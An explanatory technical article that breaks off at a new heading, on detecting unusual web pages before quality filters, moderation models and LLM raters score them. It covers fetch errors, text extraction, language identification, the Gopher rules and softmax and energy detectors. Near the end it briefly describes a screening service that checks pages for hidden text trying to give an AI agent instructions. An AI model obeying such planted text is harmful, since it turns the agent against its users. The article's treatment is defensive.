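# Detecting Unusual Web Pages Before a Content-Evaluation Model Scores Them

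## Why a model scores pages it was never trained to judge

A content-evaluation model is a machine-learning system that reads a web page and returns a score or label. The score may represent the page's writing quality, the safety of its content, the site's credibility or the page's relevance to some purpose. Operators run these models over collections far too large for people to read. Each model learned its task from a finite set of example pages, but pages that resemble none of them keep appearing on the web, and the model scores those too. Out-of-distribution detection methods try to identify such pages beforehand, so that a system can decline to score them or pass the decision to another process.

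### Three models and one catalogue

Developers of large language models use content-evaluation models to choose training text. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes a prominent one, the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Its developers had a large language model award extracts from web pages up to five points for educational value. An extract earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and earns all five only if it is outstanding teaching material for school pupils. The developers then trained a much smaller model to reproduce those scores, because running the large one over a whole web crawl would cost too much. The standard cut-off for keeping a page is 3 or 4. The mean score over 100,000 randomly sampled web documents was 1.19, so even the lower cut-off discards most pages.

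Other filters don't use a rubric. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) trained fastText, a small, fast text classifier, to distinguish 200,000 examples of "high-quality" reference text from 200,000 ordinary crawled documents. One of the reference sets combined a collection of instructions and answers with popular explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The filter trained on that set is called DCLM, and its score is the probability that a page belongs with the reference text.

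Moderation models detect harm instead. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) presents HarmFormer, which labels a whole web page in five categories, including sexual content and self-inflicted harm. In each category, the label is safe, topical (the page discusses the harm) or toxic (the page promotes it). GPT-4o labeled HarmFormer's roughly 250,000 training pages using a long prompt.

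An operator can also give a general language model a site and ask it for a rating directly. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' reliability ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two services whose human experts follow a structured scheme.

Suppose an ordinary workshop in west Wales sells carved spoons, and its catalogue page lists each piece in Welsh and English with the wood, length and price. The page has few full sentences, but it is accurate and customers find it useful. Suppose also that almost nothing like it appeared in the training data of any of these models. The FineWeb-Edu classifier would still return a number on its scale, which has no value for "not applicable". HarmFormer would still return five labels, and the language model would still return a rating, probably with a fluent explanation.

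The reasons a model gives for a score can rest on very little evidence. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reproduces a Llama model's explanations for its ratings of newly emerging sites. The model rated one site's credibility as low because it had found no information showing that the site was reputable. It rated another as medium because it wrongly inferred from the domain name that the site was about immigration and visa services. The operator could not tell from either rating that the model was guessing.

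### Why the score carries no warning

A trained classifier is a mathematical function with a value for every input. In a typical quality filter, an embedding model first turns the page's text into a list of numbers, x, arranged so that similar texts lie close together. The classifier multiplies those numbers by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

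s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The model can score any text because any text has an embedding. Its formula has no term for distance from the training pages, so two pages with the same weighted sum get the same score, even if one lies among thousands of training examples and the other lies far away in a direction that the weights ignore. Classifiers with several labels commonly have the same problem, because their last step divides a total probability of 1 among the labels they were trained on. Even the largest current models are limited by their training data and can make overconfident errors on unfamiliar inputs, as Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*.

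It would be natural to blame poor training, and to hope that a better classifier would give a middling score to a page it could not place. For filters of the DCLM kind the mathematics rules this out. Let p_HQ be the share of the high-quality set made up of pages like x, and p_LQ the share of the ordinary crawl made up of such pages. If the classifier trains on equal numbers from both sets, Bayes' rule gives the best possible score:

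s = p_HQ / (p_HQ + p_LQ)

Suppose that pages like the spoon catalogue have p_HQ = 10⁻¹² and p_LQ = 10⁻¹⁴, so neither training set is likely to contain even one. Their score is still s = 10⁻¹² / (10⁻¹² + 10⁻¹⁴) = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A kind of page a billion times more common in both sets, with shares of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, gets the same score because s depends only on the ratio of the two shares. If the catalogue's two shares were swapped, it would get an equally extreme score of about 0.01.

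That is the ideal case, but a real classifier has no examples from which to learn the ratio of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴. It extrapolates from whatever features the catalogue shares with more familiar pages, so its score may be anywhere between 0 and 1.

### What quality filters select

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined how this ratio affects a training corpus. Their ordinary set was RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared it with several high-quality collections, ranging from about 2,250 items in ARC-Easy, a question-answering benchmark, to 6.3 million documents of mathematical web text. For each collection, they trained a logistic regression, the formula given above, on equal numbers of embedded documents from that collection and RedPajama-V2.

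They scored a sample of the crawl to estimate the distribution of scores, then kept the top fraction k of documents. Whether a page passes therefore depends on how it ranks against other pages. A filter set to keep 10% will keep 10% of any crawl like the one sampled, however good or bad its pages are.

They then trained language models of 350 million parameters on the selected text. Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter, which is why developers use such filters. But for every good set except ARC-Easy, the models' ability to predict the good set's text improved at first and then worsened as k shrank. With two of these sets, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, strict filtering produced models that predicted the good set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. These results count against the common explanation that the filter finds pages resembling the good set,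 because training on such pages should improve prediction of that set.

The density ratio explains the result. A page can score highly because it is common in the good set or because it is rare in the crawl, and a strict filter selects strongly for both. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into tenths by score, stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top tenth and sharply worsened prediction of the bottom tenth. They also tried importance sampling, which aims to reproduce the good set's distribution. With OpenOrca as the good set, training on the sampled pages led to better prediction of that set than filtering did, but lower accuracy on the test questions. So the filter helps by removing bad text, and the text it keeps need not resemble the good set.

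This account is partly idealised, because the formula assumes a perfect classifier. Using prediction error to measure how far two collections differ also assumes that the trained models fully captured their data, which models of this size do not. It is harder to attribute the comparison with the unfiltered crawl to these assumptions. On this account, the spoon catalogue could enter a "high-quality" corpus merely because it is unlike the rest of the web, even if it resembles nothing in the reference set. Ranking by p_HQ alone would put it near the bottom.

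Real filters do give extreme scores for poor reasons. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt the DCLM filter and examined the documents at both ends of its ranking. Those given a 100% probability of being high quality included many noisy or nonsensical scripts, while those given 0% included a good deal of well-formed text in the style of news articles, such as a list of fashion and cosmetics companies' donations during the COVID-19 pandemic. The paper hypothesises that the classifier learned to favour symbols and mark down news because its reference text was mostly questions and answers, with some code and mathematics. Whatever the cause, a score near 0 or 1 is no evidence that a page resembles the model's training data.

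Language has a similar effect on the scores of ordinary websites. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) ran several filters on pages that the non-profit Common Crawl collected in 2024 and took the median score for each host, roughly each website. The DCLM filter, trained on English, gave non-English hosts a typical score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005. A quality classifier from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored non-English hosts lower, at 0.37 compared with 0.49 for English ones. Across some 460,000 documents, the two filters' rankings had a correlation of −0.46, so a page that one ranked high tended to rank low with the other. The Welsh half of the catalogue might therefore raise or lower its score, depending on which filter an operator had installed, for reasons unrelated to what it says about spoons. Ostendorff treats "quality" as a classifier's prediction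 of how useful a page is for training, and as only a proxy for that usefulness.

### Terms for unfamiliar pages

A model's training distribution is the population of pages its training examples came from. A page from that population is in-distribution, and a page from a different one is out-of-distribution (OOD). Both terms are relative to a particular model, so the spoon catalogue may be OOD for a filter trained on English forum answers and in-distribution for one trained on online shops.

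An anomaly is a page that differs markedly from most others, whichever population it comes from. Some anomalies are also out-of-distribution (OOD), but a page can be one without being the other. If an operator runs an English-trained filter on a Portuguese crawl, nearly every page is OOD, but hardly any is an anomaly within that crawl. Conversely, a page containing an entire novel may be an anomaly even in the crawl that supplied the training data. The literature uses these terms loosely. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) list anomaly detection, outlier detection and novelty detection among the aliases of OOD detection, with subtle differences in the experimental set-up.

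Pages can depart from the training distribution in more than one way. Semantic shift is a change in what pages are about or which class they belong to, so the model's labels may no longer apply. Lang and colleagues formalise it by adding a class, K+1, for everything new to a model trained on K classes. Covariate shift is a change in form, style or source that doesn't change the correct label. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) calls this background shift. In its example, a move from film reviews to book reviews replaces "movie" with "book", but "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise.

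Whether the catalogue is a covariate shift or a semantic shift depends on the model's labels. A moderation model should label it safe in any language, so for that model the two languages and clipped style are a covariate shift. A classifier that sorts sites into news, forums and encyclopaedias has no correct label for a shop, so for that classifier the same page is a semantic shift.

Yang and colleagues add concept shift, in which the right answer changes while the input stays the same. Their example is a model trained before 2023 that still gives Paris Saint-Germain as the footballer Lionel Messi's club after his move to Inter Miami. Similarly, a page can look just like the training pages even though the standard for judging it has changed.

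Researchers also distinguish near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which plainly do not. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an image model is trained on certain dog breeds, so a new breed is near-OOD and a vehicle is far-OOD. For a filter trained on English news sites, a parish newsletter would be near-OOD and a page of raw machine code would be far-OOD.

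### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each page a detector score, which measures how unusual the page is. The system flags pages with detector scores above a threshold and lets the evaluation model score the rest. Some papers, including one by Arora and colleagues, reverse the scale and flag pages below the threshold.

To test a detector, researchers apply it to pages whose origin they know. Suppose a test uses 20 in-distribution pages and 20 OOD pages, and the detector scores fall into three bands:

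| Detector score | In-distribution pages | OOD pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or below | 11 | 1 |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Above 0.5 | 1 | 14 |

The most common summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the detector scores a random OOD page as more unusual than a random in-distribution page. The 20 OOD pages and 20 in-distribution pages here form 400 pairs. The OOD page falls in a higher band in 321 of them, and both pages share a band in 65. Counting each shared band as half gives 353.5 out of 400, an AUROC of about 0.88. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

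AUROC describes the whole ranking, but an operator must choose one threshold. The usual measure for a single threshold is FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Lang and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of OOD pages that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution pages. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 accepts 19 of the 20 in-distribution pages and 6 of the 20 OOD pages, so FPR95 is 30%.

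Arora and colleagues use the reverse convention, which they call FAR95, for false alarm rate. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, then count the in-distribution inputs it flags by mistake. In the example, the threshold must drop to 0.2 to catch 19 of the 20 OOD pages, and at that level the detector also flags 9 of the 20 in-distribution pages, or 45%. The other convention, which counts the OOD pages let through, gives 30% for the same detector and pages. Lower is better in both, so a mix-up is easy to miss, and a reader comparing figures across papers has to check which inputs each paper treats as positive.

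### Unusual, unreliably scored, or bad

A detector flags a page for looking unusual, which does not show that the evaluation model's score is unreliable or that the page is bad. In practice, some unusual pages are good, and the model scores some of them reliably.

Arora and colleagues showed that unusual inputs can differ widely in their effect on accuracy. They trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, then gave it Yelp reviews of businesses. A detector based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, separated the two kinds of review almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987. But flagging the Yelp reviews would have gained nothing, because the classifier was right on 94.4% of them, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews. These figures come from short English texts and do not transfer directly to web pages, but the same logic applies.

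The same team trained another classifier to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on sentence pairs from a different collection. The perplexity detector again distinguished the new inputs easily, with an AUROC of 0.946, but this time the classifier's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%. Detection results were nearly the same in the earlier test, where accuracy did not fall. A detector score measures unfamiliarity, so using it as a stand-in for unreliability needs separate evidence.

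Scores can also be unreliable on pages that resemble the training data. Mendu and colleagues tested HarmFormer on pages drawn from the same pool as its training data. For toxic content in the hate and violence category, about four in ten of its toxic labels were wrong (precision 0.59), and it missed more than half of the toxic pages (recall 0.44). Across the categories, most of the wrongly flagged pages only reported an incident, as a news site does. Web crawls contain many such pages. Even a perfect detector would pass them as in-distribution, and the moderation model would still mislabel them.

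An unusual page is not necessarily a bad one. The same team estimates that toxic pages make up between 2.1% and 4.1% of the large web corpora it examined, and HarmFormer was trained on many of them. A typical toxic page is therefore in-distribution for HarmFormer, as it must be for the model to recognise it. The spoon catalogue is unusual but harmless. The Llama model that marked a site down for lack of information about it treated unfamiliar as bad, and a pipeline that deletes every page flagged as unusual does so on a larger scale.

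Using a detector can lead to two kinds of error. A false flag is an in-distribution page that the detector marks as OOD, and a better detector would produce fewer of them. Wrongful exclusion is the loss of a valid page, either through a false flag or because the system discards a correctly flagged page. If the workshop's catalogue really is unlike the training data, the detector is right to flag it, but discarding it still loses a valid page. Such losses can fall unevenly across languages and kinds of site, and a higher AUROC won't prevent them as long as the system discards pages for being unfamiliar.

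## Checks on the fetched page, its text and its language

A content-evaluation model rarely receives a web page as a visitor sees it. Other software first requests the page, may run its scripts, separates the main text from menus and advertising, identifies the language and cuts the result to the length the model accepts. An error at any of these steps can turn an ordinary page into a strange input. The model still scores it, so the site gets a score for text it may never have published. Simple checks catch many of these errors without comparing the page with any training data.

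### Fetching the page

A web server answers each request with a status code, such as 200 for success, 404 for a page that does not exist, or 403 for refused access. Many programs assume that a 200 response contains the page. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, tested this assumption in October 2026 by requesting 7,293 pages from popular sites, less popular sites, and sources cited in a question-answering dataset. The test downloaded each page's HTML, its source code, without running scripts. About 60% of the requests returned 200, and 20.9% of those responses lacked the page's main content. A language model judged whether the content was missing, and it probably said so slightly too often. When a second model reviewed a sample, with a partial check by hand, the estimate for that part of the data fell from 25.5% to 20.0%.

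Some of these responses were soft 404s, which are error pages or substitute pages sent with a success code. Zhang looked for them by requesting random addresses that could not exist, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned 200. The labelling model labelled 28 of the 172 soft 404s as real content, because the server had sent its homepage or a list of items. If the Welsh workshop deletes a spoon's page and redirects the old address to its homepage, the text that arrives is normal. A detector that reads only the text cannot detect the fault, which is a mismatch between the request and the response. A crawler can often find the mismatch by requesting a second nonsense address on the same site and comparing the two answers, which were nearly identical in 133 of 170 cases.

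Some other responses with HTTP status 200 were challenge pages, which ask visitors to prove they are human, or consent pages, which hide the article until the visitor accepts cookies. Consent pages were rare. Among the cited sources, 8.2% of the status-200 responses were challenges or blocks. Four scholarly and document-sharing hosts supplied two-thirds of these, so another list of sources could give a very different rate.

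A crawler's chance of being blocked depends heavily on its software and on the company that hosts the site. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular sites with four browser configurations. Chromium running without a visible window was blocked on 15% of sites, compared with 7% for the other configurations. Sites behind the delivery networks Cloudflare and Akamai had the highest block rates, at 37% and 26%.

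One hosting company can block a crawler from many sites. In *Web Crawl Refusals*, Ansar, Sperotto and Holz (2025) found explicit refusals on about 800,000 sites in a Common Crawl snapshot from late 2023, or 1.68% of all sites in it. The ModSecurity firewall produced 70% of these refusals, and 92% of those came from sites hosted by one group, Newfold Digital. If Newfold hosted the workshop's site, the crawler could miss the catalogue because of a firewall rule the workshop had never seen.

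### Running the page's scripts

Many sites send a nearly empty page and fill it using JavaScript, a programming language that runs in the visitor's browser. A crawler that doesn't run the scripts receives a menu, a footer and perhaps the word "Loading". Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025), part of a yearly survey of the web, compared the word counts of home pages before and after their scripts ran. On desktop computers, the median count was 18% lower before the scripts ran than after. At the 10th percentile, where pages have few words, it was 37% lower.

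The remedy is to render the page, which means loading it in a real browser and letting its scripts run. However, Zhang's browser took a median of 19.7 seconds per page, compared with 1.6 for the plain download, and failed on some pages that the plain download had captured.

A cheap check can decide which pages need a browser. Zhang's best combination of simple rules flagged a response if any of three things was true:

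- a request for an inner page ended at the site's homepage;
- the text resembled the site's answer to a nonsense address;
- the text had fewer than 930 characters.

On the reviewed sample, these rules caught 86% of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. Most of the misses were empty frames with enough menu text to pass the length test. A trained text classifier caught 91% of the unusable responses but wrongly flagged 13% of the usable ones, including complete but unusual pages such as a directory index and a plain-text file.

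In a simulation on part of the data, the simple rules flagged a fifth of the pages. Rendering only those pages yielded about as much usable content as rendering all of them, at 5.8 seconds per page instead of 20.6.

### Why a failed fetch calls for another fetch

If a quality filter received a challenge page instead of the spoon catalogue, it would probably give a low score, and the pipeline would record that score against the workshop. But the text came from the host's security software, so it isn't evidence about the spoons, the prices or the accuracy of the descriptions. The pipeline should try to fetch the page again.

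Retrying a refused page often helps if the download method changes. Of the pages that returned an explicit refusal code to Zhang's plain download, 43.5% returned 200 to the browser, although some of those responses were challenge pages too. Repeating the same request is less likely to work, because Ansar and colleagues found that about 80% of the blocking sites they studied refused every time. They advise crawlers to stop after code 406, wait a long time after 403 and wait a shorter time after 430, a code used by the shop platform Shopify.

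A page whose content never arrived should be recorded as "not fetched" and given no quality score, because the score is supposed to describe content. Repeated failure can still be informative, since neglected sites break more often than maintained ones. A parked domain, where a placeholder has replaced the site, does show that the site has gone. But some failures occur because owners deliberately block crawlers, which a crawler should respect.

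### Turning the page into text

A successful response arrives as bytes, which software must decode into characters. The Welsh letter ŵ takes two bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding. Software that assumes the older Windows-1252 encoding reads those bytes as two characters, so *dŵr* (water) becomes *dÅµr*. Stray code also adds noise. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024), which built training data for Indian languages, used one filter to strip leftover HTML and JavaScript and another to discard documents with too many symbols.

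An extractor then tries to separate the main text from menus, advertisements and footers. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) compared 13 extractors on 1,497 pages of seven types, using F1 as the measure. F1 combines the share of extracted words that belong to the main text with the share of the main text's words that the extractor recovered, and it equals 1 for a perfect extraction. The table gives results for two widely used extractors and for the best of six leading ones.

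| Page type | Trafilatura | Resiliparse | Best of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Documentation | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Service | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Forum | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Listing | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Collection of products | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Single product | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Foley wrote the extractor with the best overall score and tuned it on these pages, so the scores in the last column look better than they should. All six extractors still did much worse on shops and forums than on articles. Product details often sit in a block of structured data that many extractors ignore, and an extractor looking for one main block may return a single item from a long list. From the spoon catalogue, it might keep a paragraph about delivery and leave out the list of spoons.

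Extractors also differ in how much text they keep. On 10,000 Arabic pages, Resiliparse extracted 2.76 times as many words as Trafilatura, but some of the extra text was menus and other clutter (AlOtaibi, Alyahya et al., 2025, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*).

These differences affect which pages pass the quality filter. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same web pages through three extractors, then applied the DCLM pipeline, including its quality filter, to each version. Only 39% of the pages that survived did so under more than one extractor. Part of the disagreement has other causes, since the pipeline removed duplicates from each version separately and its filter keeps only the top-ranked pages, so small changes can move a page across the cut-off. Even so, for 7.6% of websites with at least 50 surviving pages, at least four-fifths of those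 pages came from a single extractor. Language models trained on the three versions performed about equally well on standard tests, so these results give little reason to think that any one extractor picked better pages. One of the three, jusText, generally removes tables altogether, so a catalogue's prices would be lost if the workshop had put them in a table.

Some pages produce almost no text. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, began with 1.88 billion captures and lost 58% of them because extraction failed or produced no more than 300 characters. That figure doesn't separate empty pages from pages whose content the extractor missed.

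A model that reads only text is especially likely to miss content on sites made mostly of images. According to the Web Almanac, the median desktop home page has 20 images, and a tenth of home pages have 85 or more. Site owners can attach a written description to each image, but on a quarter of mobile pages at least 58% of the images have a blank one. Blank descriptions are fine for decorative images, but if the workshop leaves them blank on its photographs of spoons, the model may receive little more than a list of prices.

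### Identifying the language

Most pipelines send each page through a language identifier and keep it only if the score for some language is high enough. The usual tool is a version of fastText, the small classifier behind the DCLM filter. As *GlotLID* (2023) explains, it represents a text by the average, x̄, of the embeddings of its n-grams, which are short sequences of characters or words. Each language l has its own learned weights w_l, and its score is:

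p(l) = e^(w_l·x̄) / Σ_k e^(w_k·x̄)

The denominator sums over every language k that the identifier can output, so the scores always add up to 1. A faster variant arranges the languages in a tree, and its scores also add up to 1.

This is a problem for bilingual pages. If the catalogue's Welsh and English halves contribute equally to the scores, neither language can score above 0.5. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) discarded every page whose top language scored 0.5 or less, so their pipeline would discard the catalogue even though the identifier had recognised both languages. They also found that English cookie warnings caused the identifier to mistake pages in other languages for English, so they removed paragraphs that recurred across the crawl before identifying the language. This recovered many documents in less common languages.

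*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) used the same kind of identifier with a stricter cut-off of 0.65, on the grounds that pages below it usually contain no natural text. C4, an older English corpus, required 0.99 from a different identifier, langdetect. The two cut-offs are about equally strict on pages from millions of websites that Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) scored with both programs in *AboutMe*. About 91% of the pages got langdetect's top score, so a cut-off of 0.99 would remove at most 9%. A tenth scored below 0.68 with fastText, so a cut-off of 0.65 would remove slightly less than a tenth. The comparison leaves out pages that fastText scored at 0.5 or below for English, which the researchers had already excluded.

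Cut-offs can also vary by language. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) required 0.799 for European Portuguese, following an earlier corpus. How pages below the cut-off are handled matters at least as much as its value. *FLUX* (2026) kept the 0.65 cut-off for English but moved pages below it to a multilingual collection instead of discarding them.

A language identifier is itself a classifier with a fixed list of labels, so it has the same weakness these checks are meant to guard against. It may confidently mistake a language missing from its list for a related one. *GlotLID* reduces this error by covering more than 1,800 languages, compared with 176 for the identifier CCNet used. *Mangosteen* (2025), which describes a Thai corpus, reports fastText scores above 0.5 on pages where only 10% to 40% of the characters were Thai. Some of those may be genuine Thai pages full of numbers and brand names, but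 the score alone can't identify which ones. *CommonLID* (2026) compared eight common identifiers and found that none performed well on every kind of text, and that existing tests overstated their accuracy on web pages in many languages.

### The Gopher rules

The best-known rules for the text itself come from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its language model Gopher. They need no training, and pipelines such as FLUX still use them. The table gives the thresholds and the share of pages that broke each rule when Lucy and colleagues applied a close copy of the rules to their English sample. A page can break several rules at once.

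| Rule | A page passes if | Share failing |
|---|---|---|
| Length | it has 50 to 100,000 words | 20.1% |
| Word length | its words average 3 to 10 characters | 0.9% |
| Symbols | it has at most one hash sign, and at most one ellipsis, per ten words | 0.1% |
| Bullet points | at most 90% of its lines start with one | 0.04% |
| Ellipses | at most 30% of its lines end with one | 1.1% |
| Letters | at least 80% of its words contain a letter | 3.5% |
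| Common words | it contains at least two of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* | 9.7% |
| Repetition | no measure of repeated text exceeds its limit | 13.4% |

The repetition rule in the original paper combines 13 limits. For example, at most 30% of a page's lines may be duplicates, the most frequent pair of words may make up at most 20% of the characters, and repeated ten-word sequences at most 10%.

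DeepMind tested the rules by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on web text with and without the rules applied. The models trained on the filtered text did clearly better on all three test sets. This supports using the rules on a whole corpus, but it doesn't show that any particular page they remove is bad.

Suppose the catalogue lists 40 spoons, each with four lines: a name, a price, "Free UK delivery" and "Add to basket". The last two lines are the same for every spoon, so 78 of the 160 lines repeat an earlier one. That is 49%, above the 30% limit, so the delivery and basket lines alone make the page fail.

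Cleaning the text first can prevent this. *Fine PT-PT Web* keeps one copy of each repeated line before applying the rules, so the catalogue would pass. But the cleaning also deletes lines with fewer than ten letters, so the evaluation model would receive a list of names without the prices that customers came for.

The rules also catch damaged text more reliably in some languages than in others. UTF-8 uses two bytes for each Russian letter, so decoding Russian text wrongly roughly doubles the length of every word, and the text may then fail the word-length rule. Garbled Welsh would usually pass, because only the accented letters change.

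### Cutting the text to length

Many classifiers read only the start of a page. One detector that Zhang tested took the first 1,024 tokens. DeepMind's tokenizer averaged 4.22 bytes per token on web text, and an English letter takes one byte, so 1,024 tokens are roughly 4,300 characters. That limit would cover less than half of the median article in Foley's collection (9,669 characters) and about a quarter of the median documentation page (16,385), but all of the median product page (2,095).

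Truncation removes more of the main text if the extractor has left a long menu at the top, because the menu uses up part of the token limit. A long bilingual catalogue that puts Welsh first might reach the model as a purely Welsh page, with the other language cut off. A detector that reads only the first 1,024 tokens can also pass a page whose strangest material comes later, and an evaluation model with a longer limit may then score that material.

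### Layered checks in one product

Commercial tools combine such checks so that the ones that need more computation run less often. Superagent's *Web pages*, the documentation for a service that screens pages before an AI agent reads them, describes three tiers. The first examines the site's identity, including its domain age, security certificate and hosting network, and can check the site against blocklists of dangerous sites. A blocklist match ends the scan with a score of 0. The second checks the page, without running it, for suspicious redirects, hidden elements, deceptive links and text that tries to give the agent instructions.

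If those checks leave the result uncertain, the third tier opens the page in a browser and has a language model score both the visible and the hidden text. The service returns a preliminary score based on identity alone while the deeper scan continues. If no browser is available, the language model reviews the raw HTML instead, which may contain almost no content if the page depends on JavaScript.

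The preliminary score needs careful interpretation, since a new domain may belong to a fraudster or to a workshop that opened last month. The final score measures only danger to the agent, so it is narrower than a quality filter's score. The spoon catalogue could pass all three tiers and still be unlike anything in the quality filter's training data.

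## Warning signs in the evaluation model's own output

Suppose the spoon catalogue reaches the evaluation model intact, with its prices and both languages. The tests that need the least computation to check whether the page is familiar use numbers the model already computes while scoring it, so they need no second model or stored training pages. They work only if an unfamiliar page affects the output in a detectable way, such as by producing similar probabilities for several classes. The form of that effect depends on the kind of model.

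### Four scores from a classifier's logits

A classifier with K classes first gives a page one logit per class, f_1 to f_K. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function, the same formula that language identifiers use, turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = e^(f_i) / Σ_j e^(f_j)

Four common detector scores come from these numbers. Suppose a classifier sorts pages into news and forum threads. It gives a newspaper article the logits 10 and 6, and the spoon catalogue 2 and −2. In the table, a higher detector score means a more unusual page.

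| Detector score | Formula | Article (10, 6) | Catalogue (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | −max p_i | −0.982 | −0.982 |
| Entropy | −Σ p_i log p_i | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Maximum logit | −max f_i | −10 | −2 |
| Energy | −log Σ e^(f_i) | −10.02 | −2.02 |

Both pages get the same top probability because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The difference is 4 for each page, which gives a top probability of 1 / (1 + e^−4), or 0.982. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. It ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log K, when all K classes have equal shares. Entropy is calculated from the same probabilities, so it can't distinguish the two pages either.

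The maximum logit and the energy both retain the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. Energy works like a smoothed maximum, so the two scores are nearly equal when one class dominates, as here. They differ more when several classes have similar logits. If ten classes each had a logit of 2, the maximum-logit score would be −2, but the energy would be −4.3 because it combines all ten logits.

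### The softmax baseline

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made the first of these scores, the top probability, the standard baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained small classifiers on one kind of text, gave them another kind, and measured how well the score separated the two.

| Training text | Unfamiliar text | AUROC | Average top probability on unfamiliar text |
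|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews by the public | Product reviews | 0.95 | 62% |
| Film reviews by the public | Snippets from professional film reviews | 0.94 | 63% |
| Reuters stories on 40 subjects | Stories on 12 other subjects | 0.95 | 47% |
| Reuters stories on 6 subjects | Stories on 2 other subjects | 0.92 | 72% |
| Postings from 15 newsgroups | Postings from 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 | 65% |
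| *Wall Street Journal* text | Tweets | 0.80 | 81% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Weblogs | 0.61 | 93% |

In the last two rows, the classifier labelled the part of speech of each word, so the detector evaluated single words. The other rows cover whole reviews, stories or postings, which are closer to web pages but shorter and cleaner than most.

The last column shows why a top probability, taken at face value, is a poor measure of confidence. The *Wall Street Journal* model gave its chosen label an average probability of 93% on weblogs it had never trained on, and an image classifier for handwritten digits gave 91% on random noise. The baseline can detect unusual inputs only when familiar inputs get even higher probabilities. An operator therefore has to set the threshold from the scores of known pages rather than rely on a general rule such as "trust anything above 90%."

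Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the top probability to find the classifiers' mistakes on familiar text. On the newsgroup postings, it was better at finding mistakes (AUROC 0.89) than unfamiliar subjects (0.75). A low top probability indicates uncertainty between classes, which a familiar page on the border between two classes can also cause. They tried an entropy-like score too, and its results were close to those of the top probability.

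When a quality filter has two classes, the baseline flags pages with middling scores, because the filter's top probability is lowest when the quality score is near 0.5. If the filter gives the spoon catalogue 0.99, as the density-ratio example allowed, the baseline ranks it among the most familiar pages in the crawl.

### What the energy score adds

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing the top probability with energy, a score that works with any trained classifier. They show that the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. For the article above, that is −10.02 + 10 = −0.02. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a large top logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference a detector needs to tell familiar inputs from unusual ones.

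In their example, a classifier trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object gave a top probability of 1.00 to a familiar photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, switching from top probability to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, so most of the gain came at strict thresholds. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) likewise found that energy separated unfamiliar user queries, which are far shorter than web pages, better than softmax scores did.

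Liu and colleagues argue that training gives familiar inputs low energy because each step raises the logit of the correct class, which usually dominates the energy, and lowers the others. But the training loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class, and it depends only on differences between logits. If "news" is correct for both pages in the example, (10, 6) and (2, −2) have exactly the same loss, about 0.018. The loss therefore doesn't require large logits on training pages or small ones elsewhere. Familiar pages tend to have low energy, but an operator has to check this for each model.

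Energy does not help detect unusual pages when the quality filter is a logistic regression, which has a single logit z. Such a filter is equivalent to a softmax over the logits z and 0, so its energy is −log(1 + e^z). This energy rises whenever the quality score falls, so a detector using it would just flag every low-scoring page.

### Disagreement between models that return one number

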